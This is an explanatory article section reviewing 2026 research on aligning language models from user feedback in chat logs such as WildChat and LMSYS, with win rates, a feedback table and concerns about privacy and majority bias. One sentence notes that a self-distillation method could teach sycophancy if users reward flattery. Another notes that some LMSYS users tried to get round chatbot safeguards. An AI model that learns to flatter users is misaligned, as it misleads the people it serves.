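Learning from users' complaints improved a model's answers to short questions but worsened its answers to the complex ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

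Jin and colleagues, many of them at Meta, had more success with preference training. Llama 3.1 8B revised its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then learned through DPO to prefer the revisions. A judge model compared Llama's answers with those ChatGPT had originally given to the same real requests. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without the users' feedback, and 52.0% after training on answers revised with it. The feedback therefore added almost six of the 19.5 percentage points gained. Ten people also preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

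This method still needed a scalar reward to decide which revisions to keep. Filtering the data with reward models raised the gain from 2.5 points to about 23. On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, using the feedback barely changed the win rate, which was 35.2% with it and 34.7% without. Reinforcement learning on a general reward model, without any user feedback, reached 77.0%.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation instead of a reward model, treating the user's next message as feedback on the model's reply. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, including AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller Qwen model gained more on AlpacaEval but got worse at difficult programming and mathematics problems. Under idealised assumptions, the method maximises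 the user's hidden reward, so if the user likes flattery, it could teach the model sycophancy even without thumbs-up ratings.

### Is the feedback noisy, or the judge?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier tests underestimated feedback because the judges were unreliable. They planted errors in good answers, then gave two models different amounts of simulated feedback and asked them to improve the answers. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

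| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Richer feedback can help, especially with a weaker model. With feedback from real conversations, Gemini fixed 89% of problems instead of 70%, and Qwen fixed 53% instead of 26%. These figures are uncertain because people often disagreed with the automatic judgements of whether a model had fixed a problem.

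A stronger Gemini model then acted as judge, choosing between revisions made with and without this real feedback. In cases where only Gemini 3 Flash's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time. Judges seem to miss some of the same problems that models can't fix without feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they can't rule out that the complaints themselves caused the poor WildBench results.

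An assistant may also learn different things from ratings than from comments. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on behavioural feedback mainly improved an agent's recommendations, while training on comments mainly improved how it handled users' concerns.

### Whose conversations

People in public chat logs are not typical of all assistant users. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Many people in LMSYS, the other collection Liu and colleagues studied, came to test chatbots, and some tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such logs could leak private information and amplify biases.

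Jin and colleagues got better results from training on conversations with 1,268 users than on the same amount of data from ten. Even with many users, though, the majority's preferences can dominate. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone, and only 4.9% a casual, humorous one.

Some feedback shouldn't affect other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out about half of the real feedback they found because a model had judged that it didn't apply to everyone. That half could be more valuable than the rest for an assistant that serves one person.
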